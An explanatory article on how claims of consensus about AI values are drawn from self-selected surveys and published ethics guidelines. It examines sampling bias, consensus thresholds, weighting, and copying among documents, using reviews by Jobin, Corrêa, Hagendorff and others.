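# Inferring consensus on AI values from those who choose to publish or respond

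## What does it mean to say that people agree on AI values?

People who build or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide, for example, what a chatbot should refuse to help with, or how much a bank must explain when its software turns down a loan. These decisions depend on values like privacy, fairness and safety, and people disagree about them. Developers and governments therefore look for values that nearly everyone already shares, because a rule with wide support looks less like one that a single company or country has forced on everyone else. They have looked in published ethics guidelines, opinion surveys, citizens' assemblies (groups, picked partly by lot, that study an issue and recommend what to do) and preference datasets (records of people's choices among AI responses, which developers use to train or test models).

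The views in all these places come mainly from people and organisations that chose to publish, volunteered or took the work for pay, but the conclusions usually cover a wider group. A *consensus claim* is a statement that a named group largely agrees on a named value or rule for AI. The group is often "the public" or the whole world.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 documents published by companies, agencies and other bodies, and reported a "global convergence" on five ethical principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. Here, convergence means that more than half of the documents mention each principle. The publishers agree only on the names of the principles, since the review also found "substantive divergence" in how the documents interpret them. Privacy appeared in 47 of the 84 documents, and no principle appeared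 in all of them.

Based on an online survey of nearly 52,000 people, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reported "broad consensus" among Americans. It said they want the benefits of AI, fear the disruption and expect AI companies to answer for harm. Anthropic relied largely on how little the answers differed between Democrats and Republicans, between regions and between levels of education. But people within each group can disagree even when the groups differ little from each other. If half of Democrats and half of Republicans wanted a certain rule, the partisan gap would be zero even though the country was evenly split.

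### From a population to a claim

There are several steps between the people a claim describes and the published claim, and views can be lost or changed at each step. The sociologist Matthew Salganik describes most of these steps in *3.3.1 Representation*, a section of his social research textbook *Bit by Bit*.

The *target population* is all the people or institutions that the claim is about. Researchers can rarely reach all of them, so they work from a *sampling frame*, the list or route through which they can reach members. A frame might be a register of addresses, a panel of people who have signed up for surveys, or a set of web searches. The researchers select some or all members of the frame and ask them to take part. Some never answer, which is called *non-response*. The researchers record the replies as data, such as a tick on a five-point scale or a label that a coder attaches to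 a paragraph of text, and then someone describes the data in words.

Those late steps can change a finding as much as the early ones. In Anthropic's survey, 64% of Americans counted as worried that AI will displace jobs, where "worried" means any answer above the lowest on a five-point scale. A stricter cutoff for the same answers would have given the same percentage or a lower one.

Salganik's example of the early steps going wrong is the poll that the magazine *Literary Digest* ran before the 1936 US presidential election. The target population was that year's voters. The frame was ten million names, mostly from telephone directories and car registration records. During the Depression, the people on these lists had more money than average and leaned towards the Republican, Alf Landon. The magazine wrote to all ten million. About 2.4 million returned their ballots, and Landon's supporters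 were more likely than Roosevelt's to do so. The count showed a clear win for Landon, but Roosevelt won in a landslide. *President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* puts the forecast error at nearly 20 percentage points.

The usual protection against a lopsided selection is a *probability sample*, in which every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If everyone selected answers, statisticians can calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the frame. In *self-selection*, by contrast, respondents or publishers enter the data by their own choice. For example, an organisation enters a review of AI ethics guidelines by publishing some. The reviewers didn't draw names from a list of the world's organisations and ask for their opinions, so they have no response rate or count of refusals to report.

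In practice the two cases overlap. People picked at random can still decline, and Salganik reports in *3.4 Who to ask*, another section of *Bit by Bit*, that non-response in commercial telephone surveys has run as high as 90%. At that rate, the survey contains the people who were willing to talk, however carefully the researcher chose the original sample.

### Random error and bias

If the same survey were run a thousand times with fresh respondents, the results would vary from one run to the next, which is random error. Their average might also differ from the truth, which is bias. *3.3 The total survey error framework*, also from *Bit by Bit*, divides survey errors into these two kinds. A bigger sample reduces random error but does not by itself reduce bias.

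Random error shrinks as the sample grows. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, the margin of error at the 95% level is roughly 98/√*n* percentage points. A thousand respondents give a margin of about 3 points, and halving that takes four thousand. The *Literary Digest* poll had 2.4 million respondents, for which the formula gives 0.06 points, but it missed by about three hundred times as much because its error was nearly all bias.

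A hypothetical case shows why size did not help. Suppose 60% of a population favour a rule, and 30% of supporters but only 15% of opponents answer a survey about it. Out of every 10,000 people asked, 1,800 supporters and 600 opponents reply, so the survey shows 75% support. Asking a million people would give 75% again, with a smaller margin of error. If the two response rates were swapped, the survey would show 43% support in the same population. Bias can therefore create apparent agreement or hide real agreement, and the margin of error does not reflect it. Anthropic reports a national margin of ±0.6 points, which describes only random error.

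Researchers try to reduce bias by *weighting*, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches known population shares. Salganik describes a poll of Xbox users before the 2012 US election in which 93% of respondents were men, although men made up 47% of the electorate. To correct for gender alone, each woman's answer would have to count about 7.6 times and each man's about half. The researchers divided the electorate into 176,256 groups by age, state, education, party, 2008 vote and other traits, and used a statistical model to estimate opinion in groups with few respondents. The raw data had pointed to a strong victory for Mitt Romney. The adjusted estimates came very close to Barack Obama's actual share of the vote, closer than an average of traditional polls did.

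A self-selected sample can give a good answer if, within each group, people who take part resemble people who don't on the matter in question. The Xbox researchers could plausibly assume this because they knew how their respondents had voted four years earlier, which strongly predicts how someone will vote. It is hard to think of an equivalent for AI values. Census tables give the share of people over 65 or without a degree, but not the share who care enough about AI to answer questions about it. Ethics guidelines are harder still to correct for self-selection, because there is no census of institutions to weight to.

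### What counts as consensus

Suppose the sampling were perfect. The claimant would still have to choose how much agreement, and of what sort, deserves the word.

In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, the political scientists Prothro and Grigg (1960) took consensus to mean near-unanimous agreement. They found agreement as high as 98% on some questions and did not count anything well below that as consensus, including the three-fourths majority that ratifies an amendment to the US Constitution. They also noted that some students of collective behaviour use "consensus" for whatever amount of agreement a group needs to act, which could be quite small.

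Medical researchers often use the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers repeated rounds of questions until opinions settle, so they have had to set a numerical threshold for consensus. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a 2025 review of 287 such studies, found that 81% defined consensus as a percentage of agreement, generally with a cut-off of 70%, 75% or 80%. An earlier overview, *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, cites a review in which the cut-offs ran from 20% to 100%. No cut-off is objectively right, but the choice can determine whether a result counts as consensus. For example, Anthropic found that 71% of Americans want government involved in the development and regulation of AI, which is consensus at a cut-off of 70% but not at 75% or 80%.

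Anthropic calls that 71% a "bipartisan supermajority", and "supermajority" is a fair description, since it means a share above any agreed threshold higher than one half. Anthropic also writes that Americans "converged on two answers" about what would keep AI development in humanity's interest, namely legal liability for AI companies and safety before growth. These answers were among the top three for 47% and 44% of respondents, so neither had a majority. But respondents were picking three items from a list rather than answering yes or no, and those who left out liability may well support it.

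A different standard is the absence of open objection. Prothro and Grigg mention Quaker meetings, which hold no formal vote and continue a discussion until they reach a position that nobody openly opposes. The agreement may be unanimous, or some people may have stayed silent because they were tired or deferred to the others. An outsider reading the minutes could not tell which.

Averages can also mislead by hiding disagreement. On a five-point scale where 5 means strong support for a rule, a group in which everybody answers 4 has the same average as a group in which 75% answer 5 and 25% answer 1. A report that gives only averages would not show that the first group is unanimous while a quarter of the second is as strongly opposed as the scale allows. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* distinguishes how far participants agree with a statement from how far they agree with one another.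 Members of a panel that unanimously rejects a proposal agree completely with one another but not at all with the proposal. Anyone who wants to show consensus from ratings therefore has to publish the spread of answers along with the mean.

People can also agree on a word without agreeing on how to apply it, which is probably the most common problem with lists of AI principles. Prothro and Grigg tested for this among registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They asked about general statements, such as that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy, and about specific ones that follow from or contradict them, such as that only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum. They found consensus only on "a few general and vague formulations". The study is weak evidence about Americans in general, because both were university towns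 with unusually educated voters and Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, disputed its soundness on theoretical and empirical grounds. But the design is good, because the same people answered questions about both the principle and its application.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) raises the same doubt about the five principles in the Jobin review, asking whether the shared terms are "placeholders" that conceal disagreement. Two people may both want AI to be fair, but one may mean that a system should be free of harmful bias and the other that its economic gains should also reach those who would otherwise lose out. An engineer would have to build a different system for each of them.

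### Why thin agreement can still be worth having

Some agreements deserve to be taken seriously even though they leave something unsettled. The philosopher John Rawls thought that free societies would always contain rival religions and moral outlooks. Rawls (1987), *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, argues that such societies could still hold together because people with opposed doctrines might each affirm the same principles of justice for their political institutions. The *John Rawls* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of religious freedom, which the Catholic Church endorsed at the Second Vatican Council on the ground of human dignity as revealed by God, and which an atheist can endorse on other grounds. Rawls distinguished this kind of consensus from a truce between interests, which lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. He did not assume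 that such a consensus is always available.

On this view, disagreement about reasons does no harm. Gabriel applies this to AI and says it is good if different parties support shared principles for different reasons. He worries, however, about disagreement over what the principles mean and to whom they apply. Because of this disagreement and the narrow range of bodies that write the guidelines, he says it may be premature to talk of an overlapping consensus on AI.

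The legal scholar Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, is more forgiving of vagueness. He describes *incompletely theorized agreements*, in which people agree at one level of abstraction and leave other levels open. People may agree on a principle but not on how it applies, as when they agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. People who could never agree on a theory of nature may also agree to protect an endangered species. Sunstein is mainly interested in this second pattern, which he finds throughout the law. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes it as a basis for cooperation in AI policy between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about more distant ones.

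Agreement on abstractions can also be useful. Sunstein observes that it made new constitutions possible in Eastern Europe, and that US legislators could often create large regulatory agencies only by converging on requirements such as "feasible" or "reasonable". But people who were not parties to the agreement later decide what the words require. For an AI principle, those people may be the staff of the company that trains the model. Critics can then hold the company to a published consensus on "fairness", but the company has considerable freedom to decide what the word requires.

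Agreement on a value does not make it correct. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices, that we may be making similar errors, and that it would therefore be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present-day morality. He argues for seeking agreement because people will go on disagreeing about morality, evidence and argument are unlikely to settle their disagreements, and building one group's doctrine into a powerful technology imposes it on everyone else. A sound finding that nine people in ten endorse a rule would bear on whether a developer may fairly apply it to all ten, even though the tenth person could be right.

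## How have reviews of AI ethics documents found agreement?

After 2016, companies, governments and campaign groups began publishing AI principles in large numbers. By early 2018 Jessica Fjeld, of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, felt that she was hearing about a new set "every other day". In the center's interview *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she recalls that she could recognise "some recurring vocabulary" but could not tell how similar the documents were. Several research teams tried to find out in much the same way. They collected documents, recorded which principles each one contained, and counted the documents in which coders found each principle. This number is the principle's *mention count*, and the reviewers took high mention counts as a sign of agreement.

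### Searching without a register

Ethics guidelines are *grey literature*, meaning that organisations publish them as reports or web pages and scholarly databases do not index them. Jobin and colleagues therefore built their own sampling frame in stages.

- They went through four web pages that collect links to AI principles. These gave 68 documents, of which 30 met the team's criteria and 27 remained after the removal of duplicates.
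- They typed six phrases into Google: "AI principles", "AI guidelines", "ethical AI", and the same three with "artificial intelligence" written out. The first 30 results for each phrase led to 13 more documents, three of them by way of articles that mentioned AI principles.
- They checked the remaining results up to the 200th for each phrase. These 1,020 links produced 15 documents.
- They read the documents they had, and their reference lists, for mentions of others, and went on until nothing new turned up. This is called citation chaining, and it added 17.
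- They watched for new publications until 23 April 2019, which added the last 12 and brought the total to 84.

The researchers logged out of their accounts, cleared their browsing history and searched in private mode to keep Google from tailoring the results to them. A document qualified if an institution had issued it, its title or description referred to AI or something closely related, and it expressed a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

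Jobin and colleagues accepted guidelines in five languages but searched Google only in English. They could have found an Italian guideline with no English on its page only through a link collection or a citation. A Chinese or Arabic guideline could qualify only if someone had translated it. The list includes a Japanese advisory board's report, for example, in an "unofficial translation". Jobin and colleagues acknowledge that a language bias may have skewed the collection towards English.

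The issuers are much as one would expect from such a search. Twenty documents came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, together 40% of the total. Japan had four, and France, Germany and Finland had three each. None came from China. No African or South American country had its own document, although some took part in international bodies that issued one. Private companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18.

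### Turning text into counts

One researcher read all 84 documents and attached a short label, or code, to every relevant passage. This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted these codes into 13 categories and merged some of the categories, leaving 11 principles.

Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, more than any other principle. Justice and fairness followed with 68, non-maleficence and responsibility with 60 each, and privacy with 47. These five each appeared in more than half the documents, the threshold Jobin and colleagues used for convergence. Beneficence (doing good, as opposed to avoiding harm) appeared in 41, two short of the threshold. The last stage of the search added 12 documents, so a slightly longer search could have produced six convergent principles instead of five. Freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28),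 sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6) appeared less often.

A document that discussed a principle counted once toward it, regardless of the length of the discussion. A company's web page with a few lines on privacy therefore counted as much as a parliamentary report with a chapter on it.

### Starting from other people's inventories

The largest of the well-known reviews is *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), by a team based mostly in Brazil. The team objected that earlier reviewers had filtered documents by popularity, and argued that a description of the global landscape should include as many viewpoints as possible. They started with two existing inventories, one of 167 documents from the non-governmental organisation AlgorithmWatch and one of 90 from the Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles project. After removing duplicates, they looked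 for more documents with search engines and automated web scraping. Their search terms included "robotics ethics", "data ethics" and "software ethics", which brought in fields that others had left out. They accepted documents in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, and ended with 200 from 37 countries.

Team members each read a share of the documents, using a starting list of principles taken from earlier reviews. One member then rechecked everything, and the team revised the list. They added a new principle only if it came up more than ten times and did not fit within an existing one. The final list had 17 principles, including some that Jobin and colleagues did not list separately, such as labour rights, children's rights and truthfulness. The most common principles were much the same as in earlier reviews, which is not very surprising because the coders began with categories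 from those reviews. The main addition to the top five was a combined category of reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, which they found in 78% of documents.

The larger collection also made it possible to compare groups of issuers. North American and European documents had the same top five principles. In Asian documents, beneficence and non-maleficence (a single category in this review) came fifth with 74%, just ahead of accountability with 70%. Governments mentioned transparency most often, companies reliability, and civil society groups fairness, each in just under 90% of their documents. These differences are small, which gives some support to the idea that the same few principles come up in most places where people write guidelines.

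A larger collection was not much more geographically balanced. It had 58 documents from the United States, 24 from the United Kingdom, 20 from Germany, 11 from China, and one each from India and the whole of Africa. Corrêa and colleagues point out that these counts don't match other measures of AI activity. In 2019, for example, China published about 102,000 AI research papers and the United States about 74,000.

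They conclude that the missing countries have debates that the search did not reach. They suggest that this was because of their own limited languages, the lack of representative databases, and not knowing how to find such documents. They note that 17 of the 55 member states of the African Union have data protection and privacy laws and that Mauritius has an AI strategy, and they cite published work on AI ethics in Africa. They write that such discussions either take another form or "were not caught by our method". Jobin and colleagues had instead taken a similar gap to indicate that the international debate "may not be happening globally in equal measures".

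For China, at least, there is direct evidence of a debate that guideline searches mostly miss. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a study of academic writing in China, found 110 texts that refer to ethics guidelines when discussing concerns about AI, only 42% of its sample. More than half of the 110 drew on European Union guidelines, so Chinese scholars were discussing some of the same documents that the reviewers counted, though not necessarily agreeing with them.

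The two versions of the review by Corrêa and colleagues seem to differ on how representative their collection is. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), the preprint, says the results "should be viewed as a 'true snapshot'" of AI ethics around the world. It then immediately argues that other sources give a picture that does not match, so the word "not" may have been left out. The article in the journal *Patterns* does not include that sentence and calls the collection "a mere fraction" of the true global landscape, which is safer to quote.

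### Why privacy appears in 56% of one collection and 97% of another

Two smaller reviews are cited nearly as often as these. For *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) searched Google and five scholarly databases with six English phrases, followed the first 25 results, and checked what he found against the AlgorithmWatch inventory, which added three documents. He then narrowed these to 22 major guidelines, leaving out documents more than five years old and most that dealt with a single country, but keeping those of the European Union, the United States and China as the three AI "superpowers". He also left out most company policies, except a few that the media had made well known, such as Google's and Microsoft's. He says the selection leans towards western and northern documents and excludes anything not written in English.

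Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, chose 36 prominent documents, few enough to compare side by side in one chart. They grouped the 47 principles they identified into eight themes. The theme of fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document.

Privacy is a useful test case because all four teams counted it.

| Review | Documents | How the reviewers chose them | Documents with privacy |
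|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Link collections, Google searches, citations | 47 (56%) |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Two inventories, web searches | 137 (69%) |
| Hagendorff | 22 | Searches, then a selection of major guidelines | 18 (82%) |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | A selection of prominent documents | 35 (97%) |

Corrêa and colleagues give a figure of 77% for Hagendorff's review, and *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* gives "at least 90 percent", but neither matches his own tables. These show privacy in 17 of 21 documents (81%) in an earlier version, Hagendorff (2019), and in 18 of 22 in the published version. Dividing the earlier count of 17 by the later total of 22 gives 77%, so that figure may come from mixing up the two versions.

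Much of the spread in the table probably comes from the choice of documents. The two teams that picked out prominent guidelines got the two highest figures. Eighteen of Hagendorff's 22 documents are also among the 84 that Jobin and colleagues reviewed. Hagendorff found privacy in all but four of his documents, so he must have found it in at least 14 of the 18 shared ones (78%). If Jobin and colleagues coded those 18 the same way, at most 33 of their other 66 documents (50%) mention privacy. On that assumption, prominent guidelines mention privacy much more often than obscure ones do, and a reviewer who leaves out the obscure ones will find more agreement.

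How reviewers code documents also affects their results, though this effect is harder to measure. Hagendorff counted an issue only if a document explicitly discussed it in at least one paragraph, unless the whole document was very short. A rule this strict should lower the percentage, yet his was well above that of Jobin and colleagues. This again suggests that the choice of documents accounts for most of the difference.

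The reviewers also defined privacy differently. Corrêa and colleagues counted informed consent as part of it, while Jobin and colleagues put consent under freedom and autonomy. A guideline that asked companies to obtain consent before collecting data, and said nothing else about privacy, could therefore count toward privacy in the first review but not the second. Fjeld and colleagues counted themes that each contain several principles, and a document can match a broad theme in more ways than a narrow one.

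In all four reviews, most of the guidelines collected raise privacy. The reviews don't support the stronger claim that nearly all guidelines do, because that depends on which team's collection is used.

The reviews share sources as well as documents, so they do not amount to four separate confirmations. Hagendorff used the AlgorithmWatch inventory as a check, and Corrêa and colleagues used it as a starting point. Ienca and Vayena (2020) used the lists in the Jobin and Fjeld reviews as two of the four starting points for *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a follow-up to the Jobin review for the Council of Europe (an organisation of European states that promotes human rights). A guideline that the early list-makers missed was therefore less likely to enter the later reviews, even when the later teams could read its language.

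### Shared words and different instructions

Jobin and colleagues also reported that documents endorsing the same principle disagree about what it means, why it matters, which issues and people it applies to, and how to put it into practice. Most documents call for transparency, for example, but some call for developers to disclose source code, while others call for information about how a system uses data, its limits or its investors. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tend to propose audits, while companies tend to propose technical solutions. Documents also differ on whether developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry should be accountable, and on whether an AI system could itself be accountable in the way a person is.

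A coder looking for mentions of privacy can count two documents that take opposite positions on it. Corrêa and colleagues cite an example from the Fjeld review, which compares a 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards with an Indian government discussion paper on AI strategy. In the Chinese document, AI may be used to obtain more information about people than they have consented to give, and this doesn't count as a breach of privacy. In the Indian one, the public must become much more aware of the issue so that people can give real consent.

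Documents also describe fairness differently. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, connects it with AI that provides social and economic opportunities for everyone. The AI Forum of New Zealand, an industry group, asks that AI systems do not unjustly harm people. A hiring program that treated all applicants alike but created no new opportunities would satisfy the AI Forum's description but might well fail the Internet Society's.

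Some principles also conflict in practice. Jobin and colleagues note that removing bias from a system may require larger and more varied datasets, while people who want control over their personal information may prefer to withhold it. High scores for both fairness and privacy do not show which should give way. The reviewers found that guidelines do not make clear which principles take priority or how to resolve conflicts between them.

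Ienca and Vayena reached much the same view with a larger collection. They reviewed 116 documents in seven languages, excluding those of intergovernmental organisations. No principle appeared in all 116. The guidelines tended to agree on generic principles but "sharply disagree" over what to do in practice. Privacy, justice and fairness varied least between Council of Europe members, observer states and the rest of the world, which suggests some agreement. But this comparison used a computer program that searched for words linked to each theme and counted a single match as enough, so it shows little more than that documents from different regions use similar vocabulary.

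Fjeld and colleagues put "mapping consensus" in their subtitle and describe a "normative core" in the documents. But they also call the worldwide conversation about AI "fractured" and hope their work will help push it toward consensus.

### From ethical principles to law

These reviews describe a particular period. Nearly two-thirds of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected appeared between 2017 and 2019, and priorities were already changing. In 2014 the most cited principles were fairness, reliability and dignity. Transparency was not in the top ten that year, but by 2018 it was the leading concern. The team also noted that the documents seldom mention truthfulness, and wrote that the growth of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) had made much of their discussion outdated. How often these documents mention a principle is therefore poor evidence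 of what organisations would put in a guideline today.

Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and their co-authors have studied more recent and more official texts. In a 2025 study of European Union policies, they found a shift from ethics towards law. Their follow-up study, *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), covers 13 documents that supranational bodies issued between 2018 and 2025. Eight come from European Union bodies. The others come from the United Nations, its cultural organisation UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the G20 group of large economies and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. None come from the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

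A legal researcher coded six of the 13 by hand and found 75 different concepts, of which 18 appeared in all six. (The study's method section lists a United Nations report among the six, but its results table has the Council of Europe's AI convention instead.) The document with the fewest concepts in that table had 30, so at most 30 could have appeared in all six, and 18 is a fairly large share of that. But the codes are for subjects such as privacy, risk and human rights, and two governments can both write about risk while wanting very different rules.

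Golpayegani and colleagues also ran a topic model on all 13 documents. A topic model is a program that groups sentences with related content and lists each group's typical words. Two team members then named each group. The result was 100 topics in the European Union documents and 58 in the others, with 26 in common. Global cooperation, sustainable development and peace were more prominent in the non-EU documents.

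It is usually clear who has agreed to a supranational document, an advantage that is lost when reviewers count mentions. All 38 members of the OECD and eight other countries signed up to its recommendation on AI. Golpayegani and colleagues describe UNESCO's 2021 recommendation as the only international document on AI made by consensus among all 193 recognised countries. A reviewer who counts documents would give it the same weight as one company's web page. Still, the parties are governments, whose citizens may disagree, and the text is not legally binding. Supranational documents can also borrow from one another, as the G20's did from the OECD's.

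Golpayegani and colleagues find a shared belief that "trustworthy AI" is achievable and that many kinds of organisation should help govern it. They also find disagreement over how far companies should regulate themselves, and a pattern of "same terminology, different values" in the use of words such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric". This is close to what Jobin and colleagues reported about company and government guidelines seven years earlier.

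The larger change is what the authors call a "regulatory turn". The earlier European Union documents focus on ethical principles, while the later ones, above all the AI Act, a binding law that came into force in 2024, deal with enforcement, risk categories and technical compliance. Accountability, a core principle in the early guidelines from the European Commission's expert group on AI, is less prominent in the later documents. But the AI Act sets out more clearly which companies are responsible for what, although Golpayegani and colleagues think it still leaves gaps for data providers and model developers. Counting mentions alone could therefore suggest a drop in European support for accountability that may not have happened.

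## What does counting documents measure?

Jobin and colleagues counted each of their 84 documents once. A joint statement on AI by the leaders of the G7 countries counted as much as a blog post by Unity Technologies, which makes software for video games. The AI Now Institute, an American research centre, counted three times because it had published three reports.

The rule is easy to apply and leaves a reviewer little room to favour anyone. But it is still a choice about whose views count for how much, and the result describes only documents. Readers usually want to know about organisations or people, and for that a reviewer would have to weight the views differently.

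### Sharing out the votes

References to human rights make a good test because issuers differ on them. Corrêa and colleagues report that 46% of government documents and 88% of company documents in the sample reviewed by Fjeld and colleagues referred to human rights. The sample included 13 government documents and 8 company documents, so 6 and 7 of them, respectively, referred to human rights. The combined share for these 21 documents depends on the rule used to combine the two groups.

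| Rule | Question it answers | Share referring to human rights |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per document | How common is the reference in these texts? | 62% |
| Half the votes for each sector | How common is it if both kinds of issuer matter equally? | 67% |
| Votes only for issuers that represent a population | What have governments said on people's behalf? | 46% |
| 80% of votes for companies (an invented figure) | What have those with most control over AI systems said? | 79% |

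Under the third rule, human rights would fall short of the majority that Jobin and colleagues required for convergence. The numbers are small, so one more or one fewer company document would change the company figure by 12 or 13 points.

A ranking changes even more easily, because the top principles are so close together. In the review by Corrêa and colleagues, governments, companies and civil society groups each favoured a different principle, so the sector with the most documents could determine which principle comes first.

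Other reviews have found differences between sectors too. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 sets of principles and found that companies wrote more than other publishers about collaboration and less about privacy and security. Governments wrote more about security and less about accountability, but only four of the 27 sets came from governments. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* covers 112 documents from 25 countries. According to its authors' summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), public bodies concentrated on economic growth and jobs, and companies on client-facing issues and technical fixes. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) covered the widest range of topics, including some that the others often neglect, such as cultural sensitivity. Those topics would rank higher if a reviewer gave more weight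 to NGOs and less to companies.

A milder change would be to give each organisation one vote. At least five organisations have more than one document in the Jobin collection. AI Now has three, and IBM, Intel, Microsoft and the engineering association IEEE have two each. IEEE's two are successive editions of the same text, *Ethically Aligned Design*. Counting each of the five organisations once would leave 78 votes. Privacy would keep its majority, with 41 of 78, even if all six lost votes were repeat mentions of it. Beneficence, which had 41 of 84, would gain a majority if no more than one of the six was a repeat mention of it. Google and DeepMind, which belong to the same parent company, would still have a vote each.

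Weighting votes by population would have odder effects. India's government policy institute and Singapore's data protection commission each have one document in the collection, but India has over 200 times as many people. Its single discussion paper would far outweigh most of the other national documents. China would still have no vote, because weighting can't add documents that the search didn't find.

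It is also unclear how well an official document represents the population's views. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews guidance on AI in schools from 35 US states and Puerto Rico. Families appear as stakeholders or receive guidance in 83% of the documents, but no document credits a parent as a contributor and only five credit students.

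Allocating votes by power over AI systems would suit someone who wants to predict how companies will build AI. The reviewer would have to choose a measure of power, such as number of users or computing capacity, and most measures would give a handful of companies nearly all the votes.

### Copies and Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs in some 350 societies. When customs often occurred together, he took this as evidence that they were connected. Francis Galton asked how many of the societies were independent. If several had inherited a custom from common ancestors or picked it up from neighbours, Tylor had counted one case several times. Anthropologists still call this *Galton's problem*.

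AI principles raise the same problem. If ten organisations write guidelines separately and all include transparency, people in different positions have each seen a reason to want it. But if nine of them adapted the tenth's text, those nine only decided to keep transparency after another organisation had chosen to include it.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this, because they lose information in the same way when they interview several people from one village. Suppose that *n* documents fall into families of *m* documents each. Let *r* stand for the similarity within families, from 0 (relatives are no more alike than strangers) to 1 (relatives are identical). The *effective sample size*, meaning the size of a simple random sample that would be as accurate as the data in hand, is

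*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Each document adds random variation to the result. Each of its *m* − 1 relatives adds a further fraction *r* of that amount, because the errors of related documents tend to go in the same direction and so don't cancel out. The variance of the final percentage is therefore 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be for the same number of unrelated documents.

For 84 documents in families of four with *r* = 0.5, the divisor is 2.5 and the effective sample size is about 34. If relatives were identical, it would be 21, the number of families. For a principle that half of all documents mention, an *r* of 0.5 means that when one document mentions it, the chance that a given relative does too rises only from 50% to 75%.

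Real families are unlikely to be equal in size, and one big family reduces the effective sample size more than many small ones. Suppose that 40 of the 84 documents came from a single template and the other 44 were unrelated. There would be 45 separate sources instead of 21, but with the same *r* the effective sample size would fall to about 8. (For unequal families, *m* is the average over all documents of the size of each document's family, here 19.6.) The 40 related documents make up nearly half the sample, so the result depends heavily on whatever the template happened to include.

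These values of *m* and *r* are only illustrations. Estimating the real ones requires working out which guidelines descend from which, and Memon and colleagues did much of this for school guidance. Of the 36 American state documents, 97% cover data privacy and 97% cover academic integrity. These are not 36 independent results, even though states run their own school systems. Twenty-eight of the documents cite TeachAI, an initiative that the nonprofit Code.org helped to launch. Wyoming's guidance uses TeachAI's template word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapted it. A search for reused text turned up 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 nearly identical sentences. The documents also cite other states 61 times, with the citations concentrated on a few early publishers such as Oregon and Washington, but states acknowledge borrowing something specific in only eight of these citations.

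But the states did not copy everything. Two-thirds of the 328 sources appear in only one state's guidance, and on average two states share about one in eight of the sources that either cites. Privacy probably appears in nearly every document because of federal law on student records, which 29 of the 36 cite. Following the same law is different from copying a text, but Galton's objection still applies. If 35 departments write about privacy because the same law requires it, they have not made 35 separate judgements about what matters in education.

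Copying also seems to vary with the type of text. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an analysis of more than 600 bills, found that states rarely copied from one another, and when they did, they mostly copied definitions. Some general AI principles are known to have been borrowed, such as the G20's from the OECD, but a few cases are not enough to estimate *r*.

A copied endorsement can still be sincere. A government that adopts the OECD's wording has endorsed it, and should be counted in full if the question is how many governments have done so. Discounting copies matters when a reviewer generalises to organisations outside the collection, or treats repetition as evidence that many people reached the same answer independently.

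### How wide is a principle?

Coders decide how much each principle covers. In the Jobin review, justice and fairness covers 16 codes, including diversity, accessibility, redress and "access and distribution", while privacy has two codes and trust and dignity have one each. One guideline might recommend a way to appeal against automated decisions, and another might recommend having more women on engineering teams. Both would count towards the 68 documents under justice and fairness, even if neither included the other's recommendation.

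The three categories with the most codes (justice and fairness, non-maleficence, and transparency) are among the four with the most mentions. This could partly be because coders find more labels for subjects that people write about a lot. But merging ideas into one category can only raise its count. If three ideas each appear in 40% of documents, independently of one another, then 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of documents contain at least one of them, so the combined category has a large majority even though none of the three ideas has one.

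When Zeng and colleagues added related words to their keyword lists, they found significantly more topics in the same documents. Keyword searches also produce false matches. For example, "race" could refer to an arms race in one document and to discrimination in another.

The category "Ethical AI Use" is so broad that it is hard to imagine a government rejecting it in a national strategy. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) reports it in 68 of 74 national strategies and treats this as considerable convergence, but the count is very little help in finding out what the 68 governments agree on.

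Researchers make different choices about what to include and how to group it, so they end up with different lists. In an essay for a report by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022), Ravit Dotan compared five reviews and found five different sets of core principles, each with five to eleven items. Dotan doubts that a review of the reviews would produce a single list, since whoever wrote it would face the same choices.

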